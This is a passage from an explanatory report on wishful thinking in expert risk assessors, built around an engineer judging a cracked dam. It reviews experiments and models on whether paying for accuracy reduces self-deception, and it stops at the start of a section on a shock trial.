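# Wishful thinking among expert risk assessors: when paying for accuracy helps and when it does not

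## What wishful thinking is and how it is measured

Wishful thinking is reasoning that makes a feared outcome seem less likely, or a hoped-for one more likely, than the evidence warrants, without the reasoner noticing. Suppose an engineer finds fine cracks near the base of an old dam above the town where their family lives. The cracks may come from concrete that dried out decades ago, which is harmless, or from a moving foundation, which could cause the dam to collapse. The engineer strongly hopes the concrete is the cause and sincerely reports a low chance of failure. The town council must rely mostly on that report to decide whether to drain the reservoir.

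The engineer is an assessor, a person or organisation that judges a risk for others to act on. Doctors and auditors are assessors too, and so are the organisations that test frontier AI systems (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) for the developers, the companies that build them. Some assessors dread the bad outcome, and some would lose a paying client if they warned of it. The question is whether an accuracy incentive, a reward that depends on the judgement being correct, brings their judgements closer to the evidence. On one view it does, because people deceive themselves less when they have more to lose by it. Others hold that rewards have no effect on a process that people do not notice in themselves. An intermediate view is that rewards help only on effort-sensitive tasks, where working harder produces more accurate answers.

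### Directional and accuracy motives

Wishful thinking is one form of motivated reasoning, in which people unknowingly bias their reasoning towards a conclusion they want. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) gave the account that most later work starts from. It distinguishes an accuracy motive, which is wanting the right answer whatever it is, from a directional motive, which is wanting a particular answer, for example because of fear, a fee or loyalty. Both motives affect which memories, rules and methods a person calls up. The accuracy motive favours those that seem most appropriate, while the directional motive favours those most likely to yield the wanted conclusion.

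On this account, people draw the conclusion they want only if they can construct a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They keep an "illusion of objectivity" because they do not realise that they have searched only part of what they know. In several experiments by Kunda and two colleagues, some subjects came to see introversion as desirable and others extraversion. In one experiment, those who valued introversion recalled more introverted episodes from their own lives, and in another they recalled such episodes faster. But what subjects already knew about themselves limited what they could conclude. When the researchers identified extraverts and introverts beforehand, the extraverts still rated themselves as far more extraverted than the introverts did, whichever trait they had come to value.

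The limit is looser where the evidence is weak. The engineer can explain away a hairline crack but would struggle to explain away a jet of water. In this report, ambiguity means that the evidence is weak enough to be read more than one way (decision theorists use the word for unknown probabilities). Its opposite is signal precision, which is how strongly a person's evidence points to the true answer.

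The same person can want both to be right and to reach a particular answer. Kunda describes subjects who watched a taped discussion among three people and expected to go on a date with one of them. They paid more attention to that person and remembered more about them, as people who wanted to judge accurately would, but they also liked that person better than the other two. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, likewise treat the two motives as separate, so both can be strong at once. An accuracy incentive therefore adds a reason to be right without removing the wish for a particular answer.

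Wanting to be accurate does not always help. Kunda lists several errors that persisted despite both rewards and urging, and suggests that the people who made them either had no better method available or did not recognise it as better. In experiments by Tetlock, people who expected to justify their judgement to others were less biased, but only if they learned this before seeing the evidence.

### Lies, errors and missing information

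Wishful thinking differs from lying because it distorts what a person believes. Suppose an engineer correctly believes that cracks have made a dam dangerous but, to please the owner, reports that it is safe. The engineer is lying, and a better reward for telling the truth would get them to report what they believe. An engineer engaged in wishful thinking would believe the dam was safe, so they would have no more accurate answer to give.

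Plain error can look much like wishful thinking from outside. *What Does It Mean to be Biased* (Hahn and Harris, 2014) describes experiments from the 1960s in which people drew coloured chips from a bag and judged whether it held mostly red or mostly blue ones. Their beliefs moved in the right direction, but less far than Bayes' rule (the formula for how much a piece of evidence should shift a probability) requires, even though they had no stake in the answer. An engineer with the same habit would underreact to bad news about a dam, and an observer might well put that down to fear. Hahn and Harris point out that work on confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already thinks, also began with a task in which no one wanted a particular answer, in this case a number puzzle. Later writers treated the bias as part of motivated reasoning.

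People may also underrate their risk of a disease because they know too little about what makes a person vulnerable to it, as Krizan and Windschitl noted in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (2007). This kind of optimism can be explained without self-deception, and more information would correct it.

### Isolating the wish

For these reasons, optimism alone is weak evidence of wishful thinking. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) describe people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited, fatal brain disorder. Before testing, these people tend to be optimistic about the result and reluctant to take the test. This is consistent with wishful thinking, but the optimism could have another source, because no one has varied how much these people want to be healthy while holding the rest of their situation fixed.

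A correlation between wishes and expectations does not prove wishful thinking. Before the 1932 American presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Hope may have shaped these forecasts, but voters may also come to prefer the candidate they expect to win, or the same facts about a candidate may produce both the preference and the forecast. Krizan and Windschitl conclude that only an experiment can show which way the influence runs.

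The experiment has to assign the wish at random and keep the evidence the same. For the dam, that would mean showing many engineers the same photographs and choosing at random which of them live below it. Engelmann and colleagues did the equivalent with visual patterns, threatening people with electric shocks in one experiment and with loss of money in the others. Participants had to say whether a striped patch tilted left or right. On some trials a left tilt could bring the shock, and on others a right tilt could. The threat produced anticipatory anxiety, which is distress felt now about a bad outcome that may come later, and participants could relieve it by coming to believe that the patch tilted the harmless way. Their answers did not affect whether the shock came, so they had nothing to gain by misreporting what they saw.

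The measure is the percentage of harmless patterns that people identify correctly minus the percentage of threatening patterns that they identify correctly. Someone who gets 70% of the harmless patterns and 60% of the threatening ones right scores 10 points. A person who always gave the harmless answer would score 100, and one who always gave the threatening answer would score −100. A habit of answering "left" does not affect the score, because left tilts are threatening in some trials and right tilts are in others, so the habit's effects cancel out.

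### Paying for a stated belief

Paying for a correct yes-or-no answer is easy because the participant gets a bonus if it is right. But assessors usually have to give a probability, and one outcome cannot prove a stated chance of 30% right or wrong. A scoring rule therefore bases the payment on both the stated probability and the outcome.

The quadratic scoring rule is a common one. Suppose the council asks the engineer how likely it is that the largest crack will widen within a year, and offers up to £100. The outcome counts as 1 if the crack widens and 0 if it does not. The council squares the difference between the outcome and the stated probability, subtracts the result from 1, and pays the engineer that fraction of the £100. If the true chance is 30%, the engineer would earn the following for four possible reports.

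| Stated chance | Pay if the crack widens | Pay if it does not | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | £0 | £100 | £70 |
| 10% | £19 | £99 | £75 |
| 30% | £51 | £91 | £79 |
| 50% | £75 | £75 | £75 |

The last column is the average of the two payments, weighted by 30% and 70%, so for the honest report it is 0.3 × £51 + 0.7 × £91 = £79. No other report has a higher average payment. The average loss from a wrong report is £100 times the square of the error, so the engineer loses £4 on average if the report is wrong by 20 percentage points, but only 25p if it is slanted 5 points towards "safe".

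The bottom row shows a weakness of the quadratic rule. A report of 50% pays £75 either way, and an engineer who dislikes gambling might prefer that to an honest report that pays either £51 or £91. In their shock experiment, Engelmann and colleagues avoided this problem by using a related rule, the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism. The participant states how sure they are of an answer, say 70%, and a computer draws a number between 50 and 100. If the draw is 70 or less, the participant wins the prize for a right answer. If it is higher, they get a lottery ticket with the drawn chance of winning the same prize. Someone who overstates their confidence misses tickets with a better chance of winning than their answer, and someone who understates it accepts tickets with a worse chance. If *p* is the belief that the evidence supports, *p̂* the stated belief and *M* the prize, the expected payoff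 in their model is ½(1 + 2*pp̂* − *p̂*²)*M*. This is highest when *p̂* = *p* and falls with the square of the error, as under the quadratic rule. Because a report only changes the chance of winning one fixed prize, participants' attitudes to risk don't affect which report is best for them.

Both methods give people a reason to report what they believe. That is enough to discourage lying, but self-deception is harder to discourage. An engineer whose evidence supports a probability of 30% may sincerely come to believe it is 10%. The engineer would then expect to earn £91 on average by reporting 10% and only £87 by reporting 30%, so 10% seems both honest and more profitable. Based on the evidence, however, reporting 10% earns £75 on average and reporting 30% earns £79. Those who think paying for accuracy works and those who doubt it disagree about whether such a loss can deter someone who does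 not expect it.

### The dispute over whether the bias exists

The experimental evidence that wishes influence expectations is patchy, although psychologists have long taken the effect for granted. In a 1951 study that used the classic card design, children drew from packs in which a known share of the cards carried pictures, and drawing a picture either won or lost them a point. When one card in ten was a picture, almost half the children expected to draw one if it would win a point, and none did if it would lose one. The difference was much smaller among students in a later version, where the figures across all the packs were 61% when a picture would win a point and 48% when it would lose one. Rotter, a critic at the time, objected that the participants had no reason to separate what they expected from what they wanted, since there was no penalty for a wrong prediction.

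Krizan and Windschitl pooled experiments that varied how desirable an outcome was. When people predicted outcomes in games of chance, such as whether a card would be a picture card, twelve samples gave an odds ratio of 2.26. At that ratio, someone who would otherwise predict a picture card half the time would predict one about 69% of the time when it was desirable. When researchers instead asked how likely a picture card was, the average difference across nine samples was only 0.01 standard deviations. Judgements about less artificial events, such as contests between teams, showed a small effect of 0.20, but this came from only five samples, whose results varied widely.

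One possible explanation for the gap between predictions and probabilities is that wishes had no room to affect the probability estimates. Anyone who knows that half the cards are pictures can work out the exact probability of drawing one. Predicting the next card from the same pack is a guess, and people can guess the outcome they want without changing what they believe. The effect did tend to be largest for such evenly split packs. If so, the predictions are weak evidence of self-deception, and the missing effect on probabilities is weak evidence against it because the packs contained no ambiguity. Urging or paying people to be accurate made little difference to predictions (the odds ratio was 2.09 with such incentives and 2.31 without), though Krizan and Windschitl thought there were too few studies to be conclusive. Engelmann and colleagues add that laboratory work had dealt almost entirely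 with hoped-for gains and had hardly examined feared losses.

Other studies examine how people take in news about their own future. Participants estimate their chance of suffering each of some 80 misfortunes, learn how common each one is, and estimate again. Sharot, Korn and Dolan reported in 2011 that people revise their estimates more after news that is better than expected than after news that is worse. Shah, Harris and colleagues (*A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, 2016) called this pattern a statistical artefact and found no evidence of optimistic updating in five experiments of their own.

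One difficulty in measuring wishful thinking is telling good news from bad. Suppose someone puts their own risk of robbery at 10% and the average person's at 40%, then learns that the average is 30%. The usual scoring counts this as bad news because 30% is higher than their estimate of their own risk, even though they have just learned that robbery is rarer than they thought. If they follow Bayes' rule and keep the same ratio between their own odds and the average person's, their estimate should fall to just under 7%. Under this scoring, a perfectly rational person would then appear to be ignoring bad news.

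The scale causes a further problem because most misfortunes are rare, so most true figures are near the bottom. If the true rate is 10%, a person who guesses 50% can come down 40 points to reach it, while a person who guesses 5% can go up only 5. Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, simulated participants who guessed at random and then moved a random part of the way to the true figure. With true rates skewed as they were in two of the experiments by Shah and colleagues, every simulated study showed a false preference for good news about misfortunes. Garrett and Sharot still defended the bias, arguing that their own earlier work had balanced or corrected for such skew, that few trials were misclassified, and that the bias survived in a new study with true rates centred on the middle of the scale.

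The dispute has continued since then. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, ran the task on events that people neither wanted nor feared, with 300 participants over three studies. They still found lopsided updating, which wishful thinking could not explain. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, found no such effect in 100 new participants, and reported that its presence in the earlier data depended on the method of analysis. Hobbs, Vozarova and colleagues (2022), in *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?*, independently reproduced the good-news pattern for misfortunes in healthy people, but their results for happy events were inconclusive. Replication cannot settle this dispute, because repeating the task may reproduce its artefacts along with any real bias.

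Randomly varying the motive avoids this difficulty. If the threatening tilt, left or right, is chosen at random, people judge the same patterns on the same scale under both arrangements. Skewed rates, slow updating and odd prior beliefs affect both arrangements equally, so they cancel out when the results are compared, and only the threat can explain a difference. Engelmann and colleagues criticise the updating studies partly for lacking this variation. Randomisation does not show that people believe their answers, which was the doubt about the card predictions. Engelmann and colleagues' shock experiment provides some evidence that participants believed theirs, because they gave paid confidence ratings as well as plain answers, and the two produced similar results.

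## The view that paying for accuracy disciplines belief

On one view, people deceive themselves less when mistakes would hurt them more. A comforting belief relieves fear now, but it also leads to mistakes, and the believer suffers at least some of the consequences. The worse those consequences are, the less likely the comfort is to outweigh them. Bénabou and Tirole set out a theory of this kind in 2002, and Brunnermeier and Parker another in 2005. In real life, people can lose far more than a laboratory bonus. An engineer who wrongly passes a dam as safe could lose their licence, and could also lose their home if they live below the dam.

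Proponents of this view must explain how a possible loss can deter someone from a comforting belief if they do not foresee the loss. According to the theory, people weigh the loss before the belief takes hold, while they still have some sense of what the evidence shows. They need not do this consciously. Someone may skim an alarming letter when little depends on it and read it twice when a lot does, without deciding to treat the two cases differently.

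### The cost-and-comfort model

Engelmann and colleagues built a small model of this trade-off for their shock experiment. Suppose a patch tilts right and a right tilt can bring a shock. As before, *p* is the probability of a right tilt given the evidence, *p̂* is the probability the person comes to believe, and *M* is the prize for accuracy. Let *d* = *p* − *p̂* be the amount by which the person underestimates the threat.

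The benefit of doing so is less anxiety. If the patch tilts right, a shock of severity *Z* follows with probability *q* (one third in the experiments). The person's anxiety is σ*p̂qZ*, where σ is how strongly they feel dread in advance, so lowering the belief *p̂* by *d* reduces it by σ*qZd*. The overall chance of a shock stays the same, so it drops out of the calculation.

Against this there are two costs. Under the payment rule in the shock experiment, a belief that is wrong by *d* lowers the expected winnings by ½*Md*². There is also a mental cost, λ*d*², of holding a belief that the evidence does not support. Engelmann and colleagues assume that λ is larger when the evidence is clearer, since clear evidence is harder to explain away. The net gain from distortion is then

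σ*qZd* − (½*M* + λ)*d*²

The benefit rises in proportion to *d*, while the costs rise with its square, so a small step away from the evidence brings some comfort and costs almost nothing. Further steps cost more and more. The person does best to stop where the next step would cost as much as it relieves, which is where σ*qZ* = (*M* + 2λ)*d*. Rearranged, this gives

*d* = σ*qZ* / (*M* + 2λ)

If a left tilt is the threatening one instead, the same person finds comfort in believing more firmly that the patch tilts right, and the belief moves up by *d*. Wishful thinking, *W*, is the difference between the two situations in how strongly the person believes the true answer:

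*W* = 2σ*qZ* / (*M* + 2λ)

According to the formula, people should engage in less wishful thinking when accuracy pays more (a higher *M*), and in more when the feared outcome is worse (a higher *Z*) or the evidence is more ambiguous (a lower λ). The table gives numerical examples in arbitrary units, starting from σ*qZ* = 6 and 2λ = 50.

| Situation | *W* when *M* = 10 | *W* when *M* = 40 |
|---|---|---|
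| Starting case | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Harm twice as bad (σ*qZ* = 12) | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| More ambiguous evidence (2λ = 20) | 0.40 | 0.20 |

In the starting case, the first entry is 12 / (10 + 50) = 0.20, a bias of 20 percentage points. Quadrupling the prize removes only a third of this bias, and no finite prize removes all of it, because the first small step away from the evidence is always worth taking. When the evidence is more ambiguous, the same increase in the prize halves the bias, because the mental cost is smaller and the money makes up more of the total cost.

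The model predicts the direction of the effect of pay but not its size, which depends on how *M* compares with 2λ. If 2λ were 500 and σ*qZ* were 51, *W* would again start at 0.20, but quadrupling the prize would lower it only to 0.19. The model is therefore compatible with a weak response to a modest bonus. It is harder to reconcile with no response to a very large increase, which is what Engelmann and colleagues found in their first three experiments. The case for the view therefore rests mostly on studies by other researchers.

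### Pay and the memory of bad news

The most direct support comes from *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (Zimmermann, 2020), in which people received feedback on their performance in an IQ test. Good feedback had a lasting effect on their beliefs, while the effect of bad feedback faded with time. They also recalled good feedback better than bad. Incentives for accuracy weakened this pattern.

That result counts against the view that money cannot reduce self-deception. No reward could have helped participants recall bad news they had completely forgotten, so at least some of them must still have been able to recall it, and did so when the reward for accuracy was larger. This fits Kunda's account, in which people who want a particular conclusion search only part of their memory.

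But the motive in this experiment was pride in one's intelligence, not fear of a future harm. The participants also had a definite fact to recall, whereas an engineer looking at a crack for the first time does not, so a reward would have to work in some other way.

High stakes alone do not make people remember their results accurately. *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2022) studied managers who competed repeatedly in a tournament with strong incentives and learned after each round how they had done relative to the others. The managers still predicted better results than they went on to get. They also remembered their past results as better than they had been, and those who made one error tended to make the other. However, a tournament rewards good results, and a manager can do well in one despite remembering past results too favourably. The cost-and-comfort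 model predicts more accurate beliefs only when the reward depends on the belief being right.

### Paying partisans for correct answers

In surveys, American Democrats and Republicans give different answers to factual questions, each side favouring the answers that suit its party. If these are motivated beliefs, loyalty biases the partisans much as fear biases the engineer. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, tested whether paying for correct answers would narrow the gap between the two sides.

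In their first experiment, 419 Democrats and Republicans took a short quiz in 2008 with questions such as how many soldiers had died in Iraq, as Pacific Standard's *Democrats and Republicans Are Full of It—and They Know It* recounts. According to Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013), the researchers entered half of them in a raffle for an Amazon gift card, with a chance of winning that depended on how many answers they got right. The gap between the parties was much smaller in this half. In an early summary of the work, quoted by Nieman Lab (2013), the researchers report that it was smaller still when they also paid people for answering "don't know". In the year the paper was published, Prior, Sood and Khanna found that payment and an on-screen appeal to be accurate each narrowed the gap in what partisans reported about the state of the economy.

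The large fall in bias from a small reward appears to fit the cost-and-comfort model, but the money may have changed the answers without changing any beliefs. People may answer a survey to show support for their side, even when they know the less flattering answer or know that they have no idea. Without payment for accuracy, they have no reason to say so. Bullock and colleagues favour this explanation and conclude that the gulf in beliefs may be "more illusory than real".

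Responses to the payments for "don't know" are particularly strong evidence against self-deception. Respondents who had deceived themselves would feel fairly sure of their answer and would expect to earn more by giving it, so those who took the smaller, certain reward for admitting ignorance were evidently not sure. The effect of merely asking people to be accurate also suggests that they had been cheering, because such a request could plausibly stop cheering but is much less likely to change a sincere belief.

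Defenders of the view can reply that the payments shrank the gap without closing it, and that the remaining gap may have reflected real belief. They can also argue that some respondents first thought about the question when offered money for a correct answer, and changed their minds as a result. The quiz results do not distinguish these people from those who already knew the answer. They show that payment makes people's answers more accurate, but are weak evidence that it corrects sincere beliefs.

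### Real and hypothetical tests

Mistakes can have consequences even when no one pays for accuracy. A prediction about a real event, unlike one about an imaginary event, can turn out wrong. In *Accuracy, Error, and Bias in Predictions for Real Versus Hypothetical Events*, Armor and Sackett (2006) asked 38 students how many of 32 objects they could find around campus in half an hour. Half the students knew they would have to search. The others thought they were just evaluating the game, and learned only after making their predictions that they had to play it.

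The students who thought the hunt was hypothetical predicted they would find 16.7 objects on average and found 10.8, while those who expected to do it predicted 10.3 and found 11.2. The same thing happened when 75 Yale students predicted their scores on 20 questions from a graduate school entrance exam. Those who did not expect to take the test overestimated their scores by about 2.5 questions, and their predictions had almost no correlation with their actual scores (0.05). Among those who expected to take it, predictions were right on average and had a correlation of 0.52 with actual scores.

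The penalty for being wrong was not the only thing that changed when the event became real, so the disappearance of wishful thinking does not by itself strongly support the view. In a third experiment, with another 75 students, Armor and Sackett told one group that they would sit the test and mark it themselves. They told a second group that they would sit it, then seal their answers in an envelope and post them to the examining body, so that neither the students nor the experimenter would ever see a score. If fear of being proved wrong had kept predictions modest, the second group should have been about as optimistic as students who did not expect a test. But the two groups that expected a test predicted 11.9 and 12.2 correct answers, against 14.0 among those who did not.

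Armor and Sackett suggest that people picture a real test more concretely. Students who expected to take the test remembered more of its details and attached less significance to doing well. None of the students earned money for an accurate prediction. The experiments show that optimism depends heavily on the situation, as the view requires, but they don't establish whether the consequences of error were responsible.

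### When the truth will come out

People may get less comfort from a false belief if they expect to learn the truth soon. A pleasant illusion that lasts for years gives more comfort than one that ends in ten minutes, and a sudden end may also bring disappointment. In the model, expecting an early answer reduces the benefit of distortion but does not change *M*. It may also encourage bracing, which is expecting the worst so that it hurts less if it comes. Engelmann and colleagues include bracing in an extension of their model, where it works against wishful thinking.

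Drobner (2020), in *Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, tested the effect of timing on 200 students in Munich. The students solved 15 IQ-style puzzles, and the computer put them in groups of four. Each student then stated how likely they were to rank first, second, third or fourth in their group. Drobner then told half the students that they would learn their true rank at the end of the session, and the other half that they never would. Next, every student learned whether they had scored higher or lower than one randomly chosen member of their group, and stated the four probabilities again.

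Students in both halves could win €2 under the same kind of payment rule as in the shock experiment. They all had the same financial reason to state what they believed, which avoids the main weakness of the partisan quizzes. The difference in timing therefore could not work by increasing the money students stood to lose by giving answers they did not believe.

Drobner compared how far each student's expected rank moved with how far it should have moved under Bayes' rule. The slope relating the two is 1 if beliefs moved one for one with Bayes' rule, and 0 if the size of the move was unrelated to it. Among students who would never learn their rank, the slope was 0.67 after good news and only 0.08 after bad news. These students did lower their expectations after bad news, but by about a third of a rank, almost regardless of how far they should have lowered them. Among students who would soon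 learn their rank, the slopes were 0.53 after good news and 0.65 after bad news, a difference well within chance.

The students who would never learn their rank rated the test as more important for their studies and future work after good news than after bad news. The other students showed no clear difference. Nobody was paid for these ratings. People rewarded for accuracy in one judgement may therefore still take comfort in a related one that is not rewarded. An engineer paid for accuracy about the probability of a dam failure could estimate it honestly and still come to believe, with no money at stake, that a flood would do little damage.

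Batmanov and Grigoryeva (2023), in *Motivated Beliefs & Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, reproduced all of Drobner's figures from the original data, but also found that 87 of the 200 students had given some chance to a rank that their feedback ruled out. A student who has learned that another member scored higher cannot be first in the group, and one who has learned that another member scored lower cannot be last. The table gives the slopes with and without those 87 students.

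| Students | Slope after good news | Slope after bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Never learn their rank, all 100 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Soon learn their rank, all 100 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Never learn their rank, 59 with possible beliefs | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Soon learn their rank, 54 with possible beliefs | 1.11 | 1.05 |

Without the 87 students, those who would never learn their rank still responded less to bad news than to good, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Batmanov and Grigoryeva attribute this partly to the smaller sample and do not regard the original result as refuted. Excluding the 87 may also remove some of the wishful thinking, because clinging to first place after being beaten could be a form of it. Among students who would never learn their rank, 25 of the 50 who received bad news made the error, compared with 16 of the 50 who received good news. That gap could be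 due to chance, and many of the errors probably came from confusion. The overall effect was small even in the full sample, where students who would never learn their rank expected, on average, a rank only 0.05 more optimistic than Bayes' rule implied. That difference could also be due to chance.

Earlier research loosely fits Drobner's explanation. Of 15 psychology and neuroscience studies in Drobner's review, 14 found optimistic updating, and nearly all such studies concern misfortunes that may not happen for decades. Eight economics experiments, mostly about performance on a test that the experimenter had already marked, gave mixed results. In only one of the eight were participants explicitly told that they would learn the truth, and that experiment found pessimism. The comparison is suggestive at best, since critics attribute the psychology results to statistical artefacts. There are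 signs of the same pattern outside these tasks. Drobner cites research in which voters became less hopeful about their candidate as election day approached, and Armor and Sackett cite a study in which financial analysts' optimism declined, but did not disappear, as the date of the forecast result approached.

People still seem prone to the bias when they know they will learn the answer, but not soon. Cordes, Friedrichsen and Schudy (2025), in *Motivated Beliefs Under Delayed Uncertainty Resolution*, gave people imperfect signals about their rank on a similar puzzle test and revealed the true rank four weeks later. Participants gave less weight to unfavourable signals than to favourable ones, and those who thought the test reflected on them also remembered the signals in a self-serving way. In an earlier four-week experiment, Cordes, Friedrichsen and Schudy (2024) gave people a tedious task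 of unknown length. Participants with more room for motivated reasoning became more optimistic about the work ahead and put more of it off, so they held the belief even though it was to their disadvantage.

An early answer does not always prevent wishful thinking, however. In Engelmann and colleagues' shock experiment, participants waited no more than eight seconds to find out whether a shock would come, and they still misjudged the threatening patterns more often. One possible reason is that most threatening patterns brought no shock, so eight seconds without one did not reveal that the participant had been wrong. Another is that dread of pain works differently from pride in one's intelligence, and people may value even a few seconds of relief from it. No experiment described here varies how soon people learn whether a feared harm will occur, so the evidence does not settle which explanation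 is right.

If the cost-and-comfort view is correct, people should be most prone to wishful thinking about risks whose outcome they will learn late or never. They can enjoy the comfort for years, while a reward that depends on the outcome is far away. Suppose the engineer values a bonus due in twenty years at a quarter of the same bonus paid today. In the worked example, *M* then falls from 40 to 10, and *W* rises from 0.13 to 0.20. If no one will ever learn the outcome, no bonus can depend on it, so *M* is zero and *W* rises to 0.24.

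Accurate forecasts of rare disasters are even harder to reward. If a dam has a 1% chance of failing within the year, an engineer who reports 0% under the quadratic rule with a £100 prize loses an average of one penny compared with reporting 1%. The council could get a quicker and more sensitive test by paying for forecasts of whether a crack will widen by next spring, but the engineer might then become realistic about the crack while still being too hopeful about what it means for the dam.

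## The view that self-deception ignores the price of error

A competing view is that people do not weigh the harm a comforting belief could do, even unconsciously. Self-deception, on this view, is like a flinch, which happens before anyone can consider whether it is worthwhile. Paying for accuracy could still deter lies and careless answers. But if an engineer hopes that an ambiguous crack is harmless and sincerely sees it that way, raising the bonus from £100 to £10,000 would not change what the engineer sees.

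On this view, evidence limits self-deception, but the consequences of a mistake do not limit it further. The engineer still cannot convince themselves that a jet of water isn't there.

### Bias without deliberation

If people dismiss bad news by thinking up arguments against it, they should dismiss less of it when they have no time or attention to spare. Psychologists have tested this with the updating task, in which people revise estimates of their own risks after learning the true rates. In one experiment, 49 volunteers had to remember a random password while they read some of the true rates. They learned less when distracted, moving their estimates by 8.4 percentage points on average, compared with 10.2 when they could ignore the password. But they still moved their estimates further after good news (10.7 points overall) than after bad news (7.9), and the distraction made no detectable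 difference to that gap. The gap in the size of revisions also didn't shrink in another experiment, where volunteers had half a second to read each rate instead of four seconds.

This suggests that people can discount bad news without reasoning about it. However, the critics' objections to the updating task apply here too, since a scoring artefact would persist under distraction just as a real bias would. The experiments also did not vary pay, and someone might automatically avoid an alarming letter but still go back and read it properly if enough money depended on it.

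Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, expressed the view as a formula:

*q*(*s*) ∝ *p*(*s*) × e^(ψ*f*(*s*))

Here *p*(*s*) is the probability a person would give to an outcome *s* if they had no stake in it, *f*(*s*) is how good that outcome would be for them, and ψ is how optimistic they are by temperament. Their resulting belief, *q*(*s*), gives extra weight to good outcomes. If the last term is twice as large for a safe dam as for a dangerous one, the engineer's odds of danger are half what the evidence supports. A 50% chance of danger then becomes 33%, while a 95% chance becomes about 90%. As in the cost-and-comfort model, the distortion is smaller when the evidence is clear. Unlike that model, Mayraz's formula does not include the reward for accuracy, so raising the reward should have no effect.

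### Football fans and a $50 prize

Many experiments on paying for accuracy have offered only a dollar or so, which may be too little to make anyone give up a cherished belief. In *Is Optimism Real?*, Simmons and Massey (2012) asked 770 American football fans to predict the winner of a professional game a few days away, and promised a gift certificate worth either $5 or $50 for a correct answer. Each fan had to type a sentence stating the reward, to confirm they understood it. Just over half predicted a game involving their favourite team. The rest, the neutrals, predicted a game between teams that were neither their favourite nor their least favourite.

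Of the fans who predicted their own team's game, 81.0% picked their team when the prize was $5 and 75.7% did so when it was $50. Chance could easily explain the difference. Many of these fans had good reason to pick their team, because bookmakers also expected it to win. But fans of weaker teams picked their own team too, and their odds of picking the stronger team were about a fifth of those of a neutral predictor. Fans' bias towards their own team remained strong when the prize was $50.

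With about 200 such fans at each prize level, the experiment was too small to rule out an effect of the money. The figures are consistent with a true fall of 10 points or slightly more. But the experiment does show that most of the bias remained when the reward was ten times larger. In the political quizzes, by contrast, a small payment removed much of the gap between Democrats and Republicans.

Fans might still have made predictions they did not believe, giving up a chance of $50 out of loyalty. To check, Simmons and Massey looked separately at 313 participants they called "true believers". These participants gave their chosen team a better than even chance, said they would be more surprised if it lost, rated themselves extremely motivated to be accurate, and said they genuinely believed their prediction. They were biased too, with fans of weaker teams having about a quarter of a neutral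 participant's odds of picking the stronger team. The prize did not depend on the follow-up answers, so loyalty could have influenced them, but it would have had to influence all four. Simmons and Massey accept that a small share of fans probably did not believe their predictions.

Football fans soon learn the result of a game, so the bias also persists when people expect an early answer, though that expectation seemed to remove it in Drobner's experiment. Experience does not appear to remove it either. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) collected predictions from fans in every week of the 2008 season, rewarded accuracy and gave plenty of feedback, and found that optimism about favourite teams lasted to the end. A weakness of both studies is that people choose their own teams. Fans probably read more about their own team's strengths than about its opponents', which could make them optimistic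 even if they did not care who won.

### Farmers, bakers and debaters

Mayraz avoided this problem by assigning the wish at random. In his experiment, 145 Oxford students looked at charts of past wheat prices and predicted the price on a later day. Half played farmers, who earned more if the price turned out high, and half played bakers, who earned more if it turned out low. Both groups saw the same charts and could earn a bonus for accuracy. On average, the farmers' predictions were £452 higher than the bakers', on a scale from £4,000 to £16,000.

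The maximum bonus was £1, £2 or £5, depending on the session. Mayraz compared the results with a theory by Brunnermeier and Parker in which people weigh comfort only against money. This is the cost-and-comfort model without the mental cost (λ = 0), and it implies that doubling the bonus halves the bias. The last column of the table applies that rule, starting from the gap observed with the £1 bonus.

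| Maximum bonus | Students analysed | Gap between farmers and bakers | Gap expected without a mental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | 68 | £298 | £298 |
| £2 | 25 | £569 | £149 |
| £5 | 39 | £645 | £60 |

The gap grew instead of shrinking as the cost-and-comfort view predicts. The growth could be due to chance, but Mayraz could rule out a fall as steep as the one in the last column. A gentler fall is harder to rule out because each group had so few students. The true gap could have been about a third smaller at £5 than at £1. The experiment therefore refutes the version of the view in which money is the only restraint, but not versions in which mental cost is the main one.

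Hedging cannot explain the gap between the groups, because hedging would have narrowed it. A cautious farmer would want to receive the accuracy bonus when the wheat sold badly, and would therefore predict a lower price than they expected. The figures in the table leave out 13 students who admitted hedging, and including them reduces the overall gap from £452 to £390. Mayraz also considered whether students named a figure they liked because they thought the prices were unpredictable. If so, the least confident students should have been the most biased, but the gap was £628 among the more confident half and £276 among the less confident half.

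The bias is less certain than these checks suggest. Engelmann and colleagues report that a later experiment with farmers and bakers failed to replicate it and found apparent pessimism instead.

Coutts varied both the prizes attached to outcomes and the payments for accuracy. In the working paper, *Testing Models of Belief Bias*, Coutts (2015) concluded that the bias grew as accuracy payments rose. One possible reason is that people look forward to a large bonus and can enjoy the prospect more if they feel sure of their answer. In the published version, *Testing models of belief bias*, Coutts (2019) used a theory with the same monetary and mental costs as the cost-and-comfort model. According to Engelmann and colleagues, only one of Coutts's three tasks produced wishful thinking, and higher rewards did not reduce it.

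Engelmann and colleagues also cite two null results from different settings. Lench and Ditto found in 2008 that incentives had no effect on people's optimism about misfortunes in their own lives. In 2022, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele studied debaters who were randomly assigned a side to argue and tended to persuade themselves that it was right. The debaters' earlier opinions cannot explain this, because they had not chosen their sides. Accuracy incentives had no detectable effect on the self-persuasion.

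### A trial with a possible shock

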